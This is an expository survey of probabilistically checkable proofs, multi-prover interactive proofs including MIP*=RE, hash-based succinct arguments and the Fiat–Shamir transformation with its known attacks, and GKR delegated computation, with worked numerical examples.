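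The drawback of this encoding is its length. A table for n variables has 2 to the power n² entries. With 17 variables that is about 10⁸⁷, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although the ordinary proof would have been only 17 bits long. No prover could write down such a table, even though the verifier could query it easily, needing only n² bits to name a place in it.

### The PCP theorem

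In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, and then Arora with Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, showed that the table can be of reasonable length. According to the PCP theorem, every problem in NP has a polynomial-time verifier that tosses O(log n) coins for an input of length n and reads O(1) bits of the proof, with these guarantees:

- if the claim is true, some proof makes the verifier accept with probability 1;
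- if the claim is false, the verifier accepts every proof with probability at most 1/2.

Here O(log n) means at most some constant times log n, and O(1) means at most some constant. The limit on coins implies polynomial length, because c·log₂ n coins have only nᶜ possible outcomes, and a verifier that reads q places each time can look at no more than q·nᶜ places across all outcomes. For exponentially long proofs, Harsha and Cotter give the number of coins as about n² in *NP ⊆ PCP [poly, O(1)]*. The theorem's converse is easy to prove. If a problem has such a verifier, a slower one can read the whole proof and try all nᶜ outcomes, so the problem is in NP.

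The theorem can also be read as a statement about the list of all nᶜ possible spot checks. If the claim is true, some proof passes every check, and if it is false, every proof fails at least half of them. Telling these cases apart is therefore as hard as solving any NP problem, which is why theorists can prove that even approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to find.

The theorem limits only how much of the proof the verifier reads. The verifier still has to read the whole claim, and an honest prover needs an ordinary proof before it can produce the encoded one.

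The original route to the theorem starts with a more compact encoding. For example, a solution of 65,536 bits fills a four-dimensional grid with 16 points along each side, since 16⁴ = 65,536. Modulo 257, exactly one polynomial in four variables, of degree at most 15 in each, takes these values on the grid. The proof lists the polynomial's values at all 257⁴ points, about 4.4 billion, whereas the list of all sums of the same bits would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ entries. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most 60/257 of the points, so changing one bit of the solution changes more than three quarters of the list.

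In general, for a solution of n bits, both the side of the grid and the modulus grow as powers of log n, and the list has polynomial length. The tests have counterparts too:

1. To check that the list is close to a low-degree polynomial, the verifier picks a random line through the space of points. Along a line, the polynomial has only one variable. The prover supplies a second table with the one-variable polynomial for every line, and the verifier compares it with the first table at a random point of the line.
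2. To check the equations, the verifier uses the sum-check protocol. The proof contains the message an honest prover would send for every possible sequence of random numbers. Wu, in *Probabilistically checkable proofs (III)*, builds a proof for quadratic equations over any field this way.

The verifier now reads a number of bits that grows as a power of log n, which is much less than n but still not constant. *Composition* reduces this number to a constant. Once the verifier has tossed its coins, it only has to check the small claim that the few bits at the chosen places would make it accept. Instead of reading those bits, it checks a probabilistically checkable proof of this claim. The full proof includes one such inner proof for every possible outcome of the coin tosses, and there are only polynomially many outcomes.

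One such composition, using the low-degree encoding again, reduces the number of bits the checker reads to a power of log log n. The claim is then small enough to use the eleven-bit proof, whose length is exponential in a power of log log n and so grows more slowly than n. Using that proof directly after the first stage would have made the whole proof longer than any polynomial in n.

In a composed proof, the inner proof must show that the bits actually written in the outer proof are acceptable, not just that *some* acceptable bits exist. Katz therefore adds a fourth test to the eleven-bit proof. The verifier picks a random bit of the string being checked, looks up the same bit in the table π by self-correction, and compares the two. If the string differs from every real solution in at least a fraction δ of its bits, the verifier has probability at least δ − 1/24 of catching a table that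 encodes a real solution. The designer of the outer proof must therefore make unacceptable bits differ from acceptable ones in many places, which again requires an encoding.

### Two provers in place of a written proof

All these tests depend on the prover having written the whole table before the verifier picks which places to read. Suppose instead that a prover reports entries on request and knows all eleven places. It can answer 0 to the nine questions of the linearity and consistency tests, then choose its last two answers to add up to whatever the equation test requires. It will pass almost every time, whether or not the system has a solution.

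In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed questioning several provers who cannot communicate. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the questioning begins, each hears only its own questions. *MIP∗=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a graph in which every point has the same number of lines. The claim is that the points can be divided into two groups so that at least 90% of the lines run between the groups. The verifier knows that the best division places either at least 90% or at most 60% of the lines between the groups.

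1. The verifier picks a random line. It sends each prover one of the line's two ends, chosen independently at random.
2. Each prover replies 0 or 1, for the group its point belongs to.
3. If both provers received the same point, the verifier accepts if the answers agree. If they received different ends, it accepts if the answers differ.

If the claim is true, the provers can answer according to the best division. They always pass when the points are the same and pass at least 90% of the time when they differ, so the verifier accepts with probability at least 95%. If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 90%. Since each prover sees only one point, its answers define a fixed division of the graph. The questions with equal points force the two provers to use nearly the same division, and the questions with different points then test how many lines cross it. The gap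 between 95% and 90% is large enough for the verifier to distinguish true claims from false ones by repeating the test.

Each question names one point, so if a small circuit generates the lines, the graph can have 2¹⁰⁰ points and the verifier still sends only 100 bits to each prover. Listing the groups would take 2¹⁰⁰ bits.

In the same way, two provers can replace any probabilistically checkable proof. *Non-deterministic exponential time has two-prover interactive protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, describes the method. The verifier asks the first prover all its questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover sees only that question, so its possible answers form a table fixed in advance. The first prover can adapt its answers to the whole set of questions, but the verifier may catch any answer that differs from the table.

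For the eleven-bit proof of an unsolvable system, the second prover's table fails the tests with probability at least 1/48. When it fails, the first prover can pass only by giving at least one answer that differs from the table. The verifier checks that answer with probability at least 1/11, so it rejects with probability at least 1/528 per round. For a verifier that asks up to nᶜ questions, Babai and colleagues use nᶜ⁺¹ rounds, which leaves a chance of less than e⁻ⁿ that the provers' answers keep differing from the table without being detected. The provers may talk to each other between rounds but must be kept apart during each one.

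A written proof can also replace any number of separated provers by listing each prover's reply to every sequence of messages that prover might receive. Since two provers can replace the written proof, they can replace any number of provers.

### Claims with exponentially long proofs

MIP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning several separated provers. Babai and colleagues proved that MIP = NEXP, so two provers can convince the verifier of any claim that has an exponentially long written proof.

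They can't go further, because the strategies of all the provers fit into a table of exponential length. A machine with exponential time can read this table, go through all possible coin tosses and count how often the verifier accepts.

The other direction takes a protocol for every problem in NEXP. The typical one is satisfiability for a huge formula that a small circuit generates. A satisfying assignment may have 2ⁿ bits, so nobody can send it to the verifier. Babai and colleagues combine sum-check with an encoded table:

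1. The prover encodes the assignment as a polynomial A in n variables, none of them raised to a power above 1. Its values at the 2ⁿ points with coordinates 0 and 1 are the bits of the assignment. A second party holds a table of A's values at many other points too.
2. Arithmetisation turns the claim that A satisfies every clause into the claim that a certain low-degree polynomial, built from A, is 0 at every point with coordinates 0 and 1. One can express such a claim as a single sum, since the squares of integers add up to 0 only if every integer is 0.
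3. The verifier checks the sum with the first prover. In the last step it needs values of A at random points, which it can't compute, so it looks them up in the table.
4. A separate test checks that the table is close to a polynomial of the required form. It does the job that the linearity test does in the eleven-bit proof.

A few wrong entries in the table do little harm, because the verifier reads the table at random points. Suppose fewer than a fraction ε of the entries differ from the values of a polynomial in m variables, with degree at most d in each, and the claimed sum for this polynomial is false. If the verifier picks its random numbers from a set of size k·d·m, it accepts the false sum with probability at most ε + 1/k. For ε = 1% and k = 100, this bound is 2%.

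The first prover in this protocol adapts its messages to the verifier's random numbers, as in any sum-check, but the table's entries must be fixed before the verifier asks anything. Babai and colleagues attribute the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to this seemingly slight difference. Two more provers can replace the table if the verifier asks one of them all the questions and the other a random sample of them. The resulting three provers can then be reduced to two.

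Theorists have only conjectured that the verifier needs a prover for PSPACE, but they have proved that NEXP contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves. These were the first provably intractable problems with efficient proof systems. Babai and colleagues caution that the verifier tosses coins, and nobody has ruled out that a polynomial-time algorithm that also tosses coins could solve every problem in NEXP without a prover.

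For problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, the honest provers also need at most exponential time, which is still far more than any real machine can manage. The construction became relevant to ordinary proofs only when theorists scaled it down from exponential to polynomial length, which led to the PCP theorem two years later.

### How separate the provers must be

If the two provers in the graph example could talk, they would win on every graph, and the verifier couldn't tell from their answers that anything was wrong. They would check whether they had received the same point, then give equal answers if they had and different answers if they hadn't.

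Separated provers can also coordinate by sharing a pair of *entangled* particles. Quantum mechanics allows the results of measuring these particles to be correlated in ways that no plan agreed in advance can reproduce, although the provers cannot use them to send messages. In a standard example, the CHSH game, the verifier sends each prover a random bit. The provers must give different answers if both bits are 1 and equal answers otherwise. If they fix their answers to each bit in advance, they can satisfy at most three of the four cases, because satisfying the three that require equal answers makes all the answers the same. They therefore win with probability at most 3/4, but with entangled particles they can reach ½ + 1/(2√2), about 85%.

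Ji and colleagues proved that entanglement between provers greatly increases the verifier's power, although it could have reduced that power by making cheating easier. They showed that MIP∗, the class of problems that an ordinary verifier can check with entangled provers, equals RE, the class of problems whose yes answers some program can confirm in finite time, however long. RE includes the problem of whether a given program ever halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. The verifier converts the program into a game with one question for each prover, which entangled provers can win with certainty if the program halts and with probability at most 1/2 if it runs forever. The original proof relied on an earlier analysis of a low-degree test. That analysis turned out to have a gap, so Ji and colleagues substituted a weaker test. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization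 of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE*, report a machine-checked proof that the substitute is sound against entangled provers. AI agents wrote the proof's 126,367 lines in the proof language Lean. It corrects two side conditions and several intermediate error bounds, but the published error bound for the test's soundness still holds. According to Lu and colleagues, Thomas Vidick, who helped prove the original theorem, has since completed a Lean proof of the whole theorem.

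The claims that separated provers can prove depend on the mathematical definition of "separate". Ji and colleagues give each prover its own quantum system. In another model, both provers act on one shared system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. *MIPco = coRE* (Lin, 2026) shows that provers in this second model can prove exactly those claims whose falsity a program can confirm in finite time, such as the claim that a given program never halts.

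A verifier who questions several provers thus has to trust whatever keeps them apart, such as walls or distance, and know whether they share entanglement. With a written proof, the verifier has to trust that nobody can change an entry after it chooses which ones to read. To prevent such changes, the prover could hand over the entire proof on a medium it can no longer alter, or bind itself to the proof with a short cryptographic commitment, which is secure only if the prover's computing power is limited.

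## Provers bound by cryptography: hash commitments and short arguments

Sending many gigabytes of encoded proof is wasteful when the verifier reads only a few bits. The prover could instead keep the proof and send only the bits the verifier requests, whose positions take O(log n) bits to specify. But the prover could then make up answers to suit the questions.

### Why an unbounded prover needs a long conversation

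No other protocol this short can solve the problem if the prover is unbounded. Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, proved that if an interactive proof uses at most c bits of conversation, a randomised algorithm can solve the same problem without a prover in time 2^O(c) times a polynomial in the input length n.

The algorithm evaluates the tree of possible conversations, as in the proof that IP lies inside PSPACE. With c bits there are at most 2ᶜ complete conversations, so the algorithm can go through them all. The verifier's secret coins may have too many outcomes to try, so the algorithm draws a random sample of outcomes and computes how well the best prover would do if these were the only ones.

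The sample is reliable because a short conversation leaves the prover few strategies. A strategy assigns a reply of fewer than c bits to each of at most 2ᶜ possible histories, so there are at most 2 to the power c·2ᶜ strategies. For any one strategy, the chance that its success rate on the sample is off by more than 0.1 shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. With high probability, a little over 50·c·2ᶜ outcomes give an accurate estimate for all strategies at once. An error of 0.1 is harmless, since the algorithm only has to tell 2/3 from 1/3. For a 20-bit conversation, the sample has about a billion outcomes, and the algorithm examines at most about 10¹⁵ combinations of an outcome and a conversation.

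For NP, the consequences depend on how c grows with n:

- If O(log n) bits were enough to prove any claim in NP, then randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time.
- If a fixed power of log n were enough, they could do it in *quasi-polynomial* time, which is 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n. Goldreich and Håstad note that theorists widely believe this to be impossible too.
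- If SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n even for randomised algorithms, then the conversation needs a number of bits proportional to n. The prover could almost as well send the satisfying assignment itself.

The last assumption, a randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is unproved.

These bounds count the bits sent in both directions. If the verifier's coins are public, a similar bound holds for the prover's bits alone, with c·log c in place of c. With secret coins the question is harder, because in the graph protocol the prover sends one bit to settle a problem for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, showed that provers for NP-complete problems (the hardest problems in NP) probably can't send so few bits, even with secret coins. If O(log n) bits from the prover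 were enough, a fixed number of messages would suffice to prove formulas unsatisfiable, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. If the honest prover also always convinced the verifier of true statements, NP would equal coNP, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a short written proof of unsatisfiability.

### Committing to a proof with a hash tree

All these limits disappear, as far as anyone knows, if the prover has limited computing power. A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a short string, say 256 bits. Two different inputs with the same hash form a *collision*. Collisions must exist, since there are more inputs than hashes, but a hash function is *collision-resistant* if no feasible computation finds one. For a good 256-bit hash, the best general way to find one is to hash about 2¹²⁸ inputs and look for a repeat. At 10¹⁸ hashes a second, that takes about ten trillion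 years.

A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. Someone who has published the hash of a file can't later produce a different file that matches it. But to check one block of the file against the hash, the recipient would need the whole file. Keeping a separate hash for each block solves this problem when there are few blocks. A user who wants to check eight downloaded files, for example, can store eight hashes (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020). For a proof of 2³⁰ blocks, about a billion, the hashes would take up 34 gigabytes.

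A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, compresses the list to a single hash. The prover hashes every block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the *root*. With four blocks A, B, C and D, the root is the hash of two hashes, one made from A and B and the other from C and D. To open block C, the prover sends C, the hash of D and the hash made from A and B. The verifier can then compute the root and compare it with the one the prover sent earlier.

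In a tree over 2³⁰ blocks, each block is 30 levels below the root, and the prover has to send one neighbouring hash per level. At 32 bytes per hash, this takes 960 bytes. The verifier computes 31 hashes to check the opening. If the proof were a thousand times longer, each opening would need only ten more hashes.

### Kilian's protocol

In 1992, Joe Kilian combined the hash tree with probabilistically checkable proofs. His protocol takes four messages:

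1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a collision-resistant family and sends its description to the prover.
2. The prover writes out the encoded proof, builds the hash tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses the coins that determine which places to read, and sends them.
4. The prover sends the blocks at those places, each with its path of neighbouring hashes. The verifier recomputes the root from every block, then runs the usual test on the blocks, and accepts if everything matches.

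The verifier picks a fresh hash function each time because any fixed function has collisions, and a cheating prover might have one of them built in. The verifier can still make its random choices public.

Suppose each test reads three 32-byte blocks and a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2. Forty tests then reduce that probability to at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

| What the prover holds or sends | Size |
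|---|---|
| Encoded proof, 2³⁰ blocks | 34 gigabytes |
| Root | 32 bytes |
| One opened block with its path | 992 bytes |
| 120 opened blocks with their paths | 119 kilobytes |

In general, the conversation grows only as a power of log n. Goldreich and Håstad's theorem makes conversations this short implausible for an interactive proof. Given an ordinary NP proof, the honest prover can write the encoding and build the tree in polynomial time.

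### Where soundness depends on collisions

An unbounded prover could break Kilian's protocol. There are 2 to the power 2³⁸ possible proofs of 34 gigabytes and only 2²⁵⁶ possible roots, so an enormous number of proofs must share some root. The prover could find such proofs and choose which one to open after seeing the questions.

A bounded prover can't open the same place with two different blocks, C and C′, without finding a collision. If both paths lead to the same root, they share a hash at the top but end in different blocks at the bottom. Somewhere between, the hashes must agree while the inputs to the hash function differ, and those two inputs are a collision.

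*Rewinding* turns this into a proof of soundness. Suppose a program convinces the verifier of a false claim too often. An attacker on the hash function runs the program until it has sent the root, saves its state, and repeatedly restarts it from that state with fresh questions. The attacker writes each opened block into a blank copy of the proof. If two runs give different blocks for the same place, the attacker has a collision. Otherwise, the copy fills up with a single fixed proof that passes the tests more often than the soundness of the encoded proof allows for a false claim. This is a contradiction, so the attacker must find a collision.

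Soundness breaks in the last message if the prover can open one position in the commitment to either of two values, choosing whichever suits the questions. A single accidental collision between meaningless strings wouldn't be enough to fake a proof, but it would remove the guarantee. A prover who could produce suitable collisions at will could invent all its answers after seeing the questions, as if it had never made a commitment.

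Rewinding also determines how strong the hash function must be. The attacker has to visit most of a billion places, so its running time is at least the length of the proof. If the hash length grows only as a power of log n, time polynomial in n is far more than polynomial in the hash length. Kilian's theorem, as Goldreich and Håstad state it, therefore assumes that even circuits of *subexponential* size (larger than polynomial but smaller than fully exponential) cannot find collisions.

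### Removing the verifier's messages

Like other proofs that depend on the verifier's own coins, Kilian's protocol convinces only the person who asks the questions. In 1994, Silvio Micali removed this restriction with a trick that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had introduced in 1986 for digital signatures, in which the prover computes the verifier's coins by hashing the conversation so far. In Micali's version of Kilian's protocol, the prover hashes the claim and the root, uses the hash to pick the places, and publishes the root and the opened blocks. Anyone can repeat the calculation. The result is a *succinct non-interactive argument*, or SNARG.

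The prover still has to fix the root before it learns the questions, but it can now try again in private. It changes one unimportant block, computes the new root, and looks at the new questions. If a false proof passes with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, the prover needs about 2⁴⁰ attempts, or 3 × 10¹³ hashes, which a modern graphics card can compute within hours. An error that is small enough for a live conversation can therefore be much too large here, so *Tight Security Bounds for Micali's SNARGs* requires a probabilistically checkable proof with a sufficiently small error.

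Such an argument is (t, ε)-sound if a cheating prover that computes at most t hashes succeeds with probability at most ε. For t = 2⁸⁰ and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, a single attempt to cheat must succeed with probability no more than about 2⁻¹²⁰. The verifier therefore needs 120 tests instead of 40, and the argument grows to about 360 kilobytes.

In protocols with several rounds, the prover can also return to an earlier round and continue from there with a different message. The interactive protocol must remain sound even if the prover can rewind the verifier in this way, a property called *state-restoration soundness*.

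Developers can also easily make mistakes when programming the hash. In several modern proof systems, they left the public claim out of the hash's input, so a prover could change the claim without changing the questions. The prover could then often fit a false claim to a transcript it had already prepared.

### The random-oracle model

To prove that Micali's construction is sound, cryptographers replace the hash function with a *random oracle*, which returns fresh random bits for each new query and the same bits for a repeated query. Anyone, including a cheating prover, can query the oracle, and there is no other way to learn anything about its outputs. The model limits the number of queries the prover can make and assumes nothing else about its computing power.

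Unlike a random oracle, a real hash function is a short public program, so a prover can study it, rewrite it or build it into another program. A proof in the random-oracle model covers only attacks that use the hash function as a black box.

Within the model, theorists know fairly precisely how short arguments can be. In *Lower Bound on SNARGs in the Random Oracle Model*, Haitner, Nukrai and Yogev give the length of Micali's arguments as proportional to (log(t/ε))²·log n. In 2021, Alessandro Chiesa and Eylon Yogev reduced this to log(t/ε)·log t·log n. With t = 2⁸⁰ and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, the factor multiplying log n falls from 120 × 120 = 14,400 to 120 × 80 = 9,600.

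A year earlier, the same two researchers had asked whether such arguments need encoded proofs at all. They proved that designers can't avoid spot-checkable proofs in the random-oracle model, because any succinct argument there can be turned into an *interactive oracle proof*. In such a proof, the prover writes a long string in every round, and the verifier reads only a few places of each string and sends random messages between rounds. A probabilistically checkable proof is the special case with a single string. The shorter the argument, the fewer places the verifier of the resulting proof reads.

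Chiesa and Yogev then showed that an interactive oracle proof with very few reads and a very small error would give a fast algorithm for the problem itself. For hard problems, the verifier of a succinct argument therefore needs more than a very small number of queries to the oracle. Haitner and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound on the argument's length. An argument of s bits can carry useful information about roughly s/log t of the oracle's answers at most. A modified verifier can guess which answers these are, query the oracle for them and choose the rest at random. It rarely accepts true claims, but it still accepts them more often than false ones. A very short argument would therefore give a verifier that makes fewer queries than Chiesa and Yogev's result allows.

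The resulting lower bound is log(t/ε)·log t, so Chiesa and Yogev's construction is optimal up to factors of log n. The bound applies to arguments whose verifier makes queries that don't depend on earlier answers, and which stay sound even if the prover can have individual oracle answers redrawn. Haitner and colleagues know of no natural construction outside this family. The bound also depends on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if P equaled NP, the verifier could check claims in NP without reading any argument.

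Arguments based on the algebra of certain groups and pairings are shorter than those that use only hashing. Their length is proportional to log(t/ε), or about 120 units in the example. However, a quantum computer could break them, while nobody knows how one could break arguments that use only hashing.

### A proof of a false statement

A protocol can be secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function. In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003), Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai constructed secure three-message identification schemes for which the Fiat–Shamir method gives insecure signatures, whatever hash function the designer chooses. Examples of this kind typically contain a trapdoor that makes the verifier also accept if the prover committed at the start to a short program that predicts the verifier's next message. The trapdoor is useless in a live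 conversation, because the verifier's message is random and nobody can predict it. Once a hash function generates that message instead, the prover can commit to the hash function's own program, which predicts it correctly.

Many people regarded these examples as harmless because no sensible engineer would build such a trapdoor. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a proof system that nobody had designed to fail. The prover in this system commits to a private input, then applies sum-check to a circuit layer by layer to prove that the circuit gives certain outputs on that input.

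A simplified version with two outputs, y₀ and y₁, shows how the attack works. The prover claims to know an input for which both outputs are 0. The verifier checks both outputs at once using the line y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)X, which equals y₀ at X = 0 and y₁ at X = 1. After the prover commits to its input, the verifier picks a random number r and asks for a proof that the line is 0 at r. If either output differs from 0, the line is 0 at no more than one point, which a random r will almost certainly miss.

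With Fiat–Shamir, r is a hash of the commitment. The attacker designs a circuit that does the following:

1. It computes the commitment to its own input.
2. It hashes this commitment and so obtains r.
3. It outputs y₀ = r and y₁ = r − 1.

The two outputs are never both 0, so the claim is false for every possible input. But the line is now r − X, which is 0 at the point r. If r is 5, for example, the outputs are 5 and 4, and the line 5 − X is 0 at 5. The prover can truthfully show this and follow the rest of the protocol honestly, so the verifier accepts. If the hash also covers a digest of the circuit, the attacker computes that digest once the circuit is finished and passes it in as part of the input.

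A live verifier would catch the same prover, because the circuit can't contain a number the verifier hasn't picked yet. The attack is also consistent with the security proof in the random-oracle model, because a circuit can't contain a random oracle. Claims about computations that query an oracle raise separate difficulties.

Khovratovich and colleagues showed that for any circuit and any desired output, right or wrong, they could construct a second circuit that computes the same function, along with a proof the verifier accepts that it gives the desired output. A user therefore can't rule out the attack by testing what a circuit does, or even by proving that it computes the right function, because the system's security depends on how the circuit is written.

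However, the attack requires a proof system that accepts circuits deep enough to compute both the commitment and the hash, and an attacker who can choose the circuit knowing which hash function the system uses. The researchers also found variants whose circuits don't depend on the particular hash function and commitment, but these require either very deep circuits or further assumptions. Circuits that compute hashes are common in practice, since designers often use one proof to show that another proof is valid.

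### Replies and repairs

Experts disagreed about how dangerous the attack was in practice. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* described the vulnerable cases as still highly contrived and saw no route to attacks on real systems. A Quanta article, excerpted in Hasnain's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies*, reported Yogev's view that the attack "could be easily used to actually steal money" and Ran Canetti's suggestion that it might be time to revise many other things cryptographers thought they had proven. A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) drew the wider lesson that ideal models sometimes create confidence in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world".

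The risk depends largely on who writes the circuit. If a company writes its own circuit and the circuit computes no hashes, the known attack doesn't apply. A blockchain that accepts proofs about strangers' programs is at greater risk, because a stranger could hide the extra steps in a program that looks correct and passes every test.

An obvious repair is to make the hash function require more computation than any circuit the system accepts, so that no circuit can compute its own challenge. This adds little computation if the circuits are shallow and a great deal if they are not. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) propose adding a new kind of *proof of work*, a puzzle that takes some effort to solve, to the calculation of the challenge. They model the known attacks in a setting where circuits can also query the oracle, and prove that the ordinary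 transformation fails there while theirs remains secure. An attack on the new version would have to use some other idea, but this is evidence from an idealised model and doesn't establish security for any particular hash function.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) also extends the limitations shown by these attacks to R1CS, a widely used format that states a claim as a list of quadratic equations.

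### What standard assumptions provide in 2026

The attacked system is an argument, since a short commitment can't bind an unbounded prover. The case for Fiat–Shamir is stronger for interactive proofs. In sum-check, a prover who sends a false polynomial can escape detection only if the verifier picks one of a few lucky numbers. The non-interactive version is sound if nobody can find a false polynomial whose hash is one of its own lucky numbers. Such a hash function is called *correlation-intractable*, and for suitable protocols cryptographers can construct one from *learning with errors*, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. With such functions, Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin obtained short non-interactive arguments in 2021 for every computation that runs in polynomial time. These results don't conflict with the attack, in which the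 attacker chooses a circuit large enough for a given hash function, because here the designer chooses a hash function strong enough for computations of a given size.

In 2011, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed that the usual type of security proof, which turns any successful cheat into an efficient attack on a standard problem, can't establish the soundness of SNARGs for NP. Their result covers every *falsifiable* assumption, one that a challenger can test by playing a game against a would-be attacker. It doesn't rule out proofs in which the attack takes much longer than the cheat. In 2024, Brent Waters and David Wu used a proof of this kind to construct SNARGs for NP from *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs that cryptographers can base on well-studied problems. Existing obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use.

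Cryptographers are still looking for ways to justify the constructions used in practice. Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, revised in September 2026, identify a cryptographic tool that would make Micali's construction secure under weaker assumptions than a random oracle. They also show that no attack can break their version of the construction for every choice of its components, but which components are safe remains open. *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries* (2025) examines whether Goldwasser and Kalai's impossibility result still holds if the cheating prover can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. For deployed arguments about NP claims that use only hashing, trust still rests mainly on the random-oracle model, together with the lack of a published attack on the particular hash function and circuit in use.

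## Delegated computation: an efficient honest prover and a very weak verifier

Interactive proofs would be a natural way to check work done on someone else's computer, but no real machine could play the honest prover in Shamir's protocol, even for an easy computation. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) look for proofs whose honest prover runs in polynomial time. They call these proofs "for muggles", after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, in contrast to the wizard Merlin.

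A polynomial-time honest prover can only prove claims that a polynomial-time verifier could settle alone, so the verifier has to be much faster than the computation it checks. A proof is *doubly efficient* if the honest prover's time is polynomial in the time T of the original computation and the verifier's time is far below T. One possible use is volunteer computing, where a volunteer searching for Mersenne primes, for example, might falsely report that a range of numbers contains none. Soundness must still hold against provers with unlimited computing power, so the proof cannot rely on the security of hash functions or on other cryptographic assumptions.

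### From one layer of a circuit to the next

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum first presented their protocol, now known as GKR, in 2008. It checks the output of a circuit whose gates each add or multiply two numbers. The gates form layers, with the output at the top and the input at the bottom, and each gate takes its two numbers from the layer below. The version here is slightly simpler than the original because it labels gates with bits and encodes each layer as in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013).

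If a layer has 2ᵐ gates, each gate's label has m bits. The layer's encoding is the polynomial in m variables that equals each gate's value at that gate's label, with no variable raised to a power above 1. Changing any of the gate values changes the encoding at all but at most a fraction m/p of the points, where p is the prime modulus, so checking the encoding at one random point can catch an error in any gate.

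Two more polynomials describe the wiring. For three labels z, a and b, add(z, a, b) is 1 if gate z adds gates a and b, and 0 otherwise, and mult(z, a, b) does the same for multiplication. If V encodes one layer and W the layer below, then V(z) is the sum, over all pairs of labels a and b, of

add(z, a, b)·(W(a) + W(b)) + mult(z, a, b)·W(a)·W(b).

This also holds when z is not a label, so the parties can use sum-check:

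1. The verifier starts with a claimed value of V at one point z.
2. Sum-check reduces this claim to the value of the expression above at random points a and b. The verifier computes add and mult there, and the prover supplies W(a) and W(b).
3. The parties merge the two claims about W into one, much as in the protocol for the permanent. The prover sends the values of W along the line through a and b, as a polynomial in one variable t. If it gives the two supplied values at a and b, the verifier picks a random t, and the polynomial's value there becomes the new claim, about a single point of W.
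4. The parties repeat this for the next layer down. At the bottom, the verifier computes the encoding of the input itself.

An example circuit has inputs 2, 4, 3 and 5 and works modulo 101. The middle layer computes 2 + 4 = 6 and 3·5 = 15, and the output is 6·15 = 90. The middle gates have labels 0 and 1, so the encoding of their values is W(x) = 6 + 9x. The output gate multiplies gate 0 by gate 1, which gives the wiring polynomial (1 − a)·b.

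| Variable | Claimed total | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Verifier picks | New claimed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 67X² + 45X + 90 | 90 + 0 = 90 | 3 | 20 |
| b | 20 | 12X² + 8X | 0 + 20 = 20 | 2 | 64 |

The prover now sends W(3) = 33 and W(2) = 24, and the verifier confirms that (1 − 3)·2·33·24 is 64 modulo 101. To merge the two claims, the prover sends 24 + 9t as the formula for W(2 + t). This equals 24 at t = 0 and 33 at t = 1, matching the two claims. If the verifier picks t = 5, the remaining claim is that W(7) = 69. This claim involves both middle gates, since W(7) = 7·15 − 6·6. One more phase turns it into a claim about the encoding of the inputs, 2 + x + 2y, which the verifier can evaluate at any point.

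If the prover instead claims an output of 91, sum-check almost always leaves it with at least one false claim about a value of W. The polynomial the prover sends for the line must then also be false, which means it agrees with the true one for at most m choices of t. The error therefore almost certainly persists down to the input, where the verifier detects it.

Without the merging step, the number of claims would double at every layer, passing a million after 20. Merging also replaces the fixed table used in probabilistically checkable proofs. A GKR prover never commits to its encodings, but it must prove every value it gives by answering questions about the layer below.

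### What it costs

For a circuit with 20 layers of up to 2²⁰ gates, a and b have 20 bits each, so sum-check takes 40 rounds per layer, or 800 in all. Each layer also needs one merging step. Each sum-check message has three coefficients and each merging message has 21, so with the prime modulus p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the prover sends about 23 kilobytes. A false output goes undetected in one layer with probability at most 80/p in sum-check and 20/p in merging, so the total error is at most 2,000/p, or less than 10⁻¹⁵. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses the same modulus in a task where language-model agents play the GKR prover.

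For a circuit with S gates, depth d and an input of length n, Goldwasser and colleagues prove these bounds:

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's time | polynomial in S |
| Verifier's time | (n + d) times a power of log S |
| Communication | d times a power of log S |

The verifier saves more work when the circuit is larger compared with its input. If the example circuit has a million input numbers, the verifier needs at least a million steps to read them, while evaluating all the gates takes only about 21 million. With a thousand input numbers and simple wiring, the verifier needs only thousands of steps.

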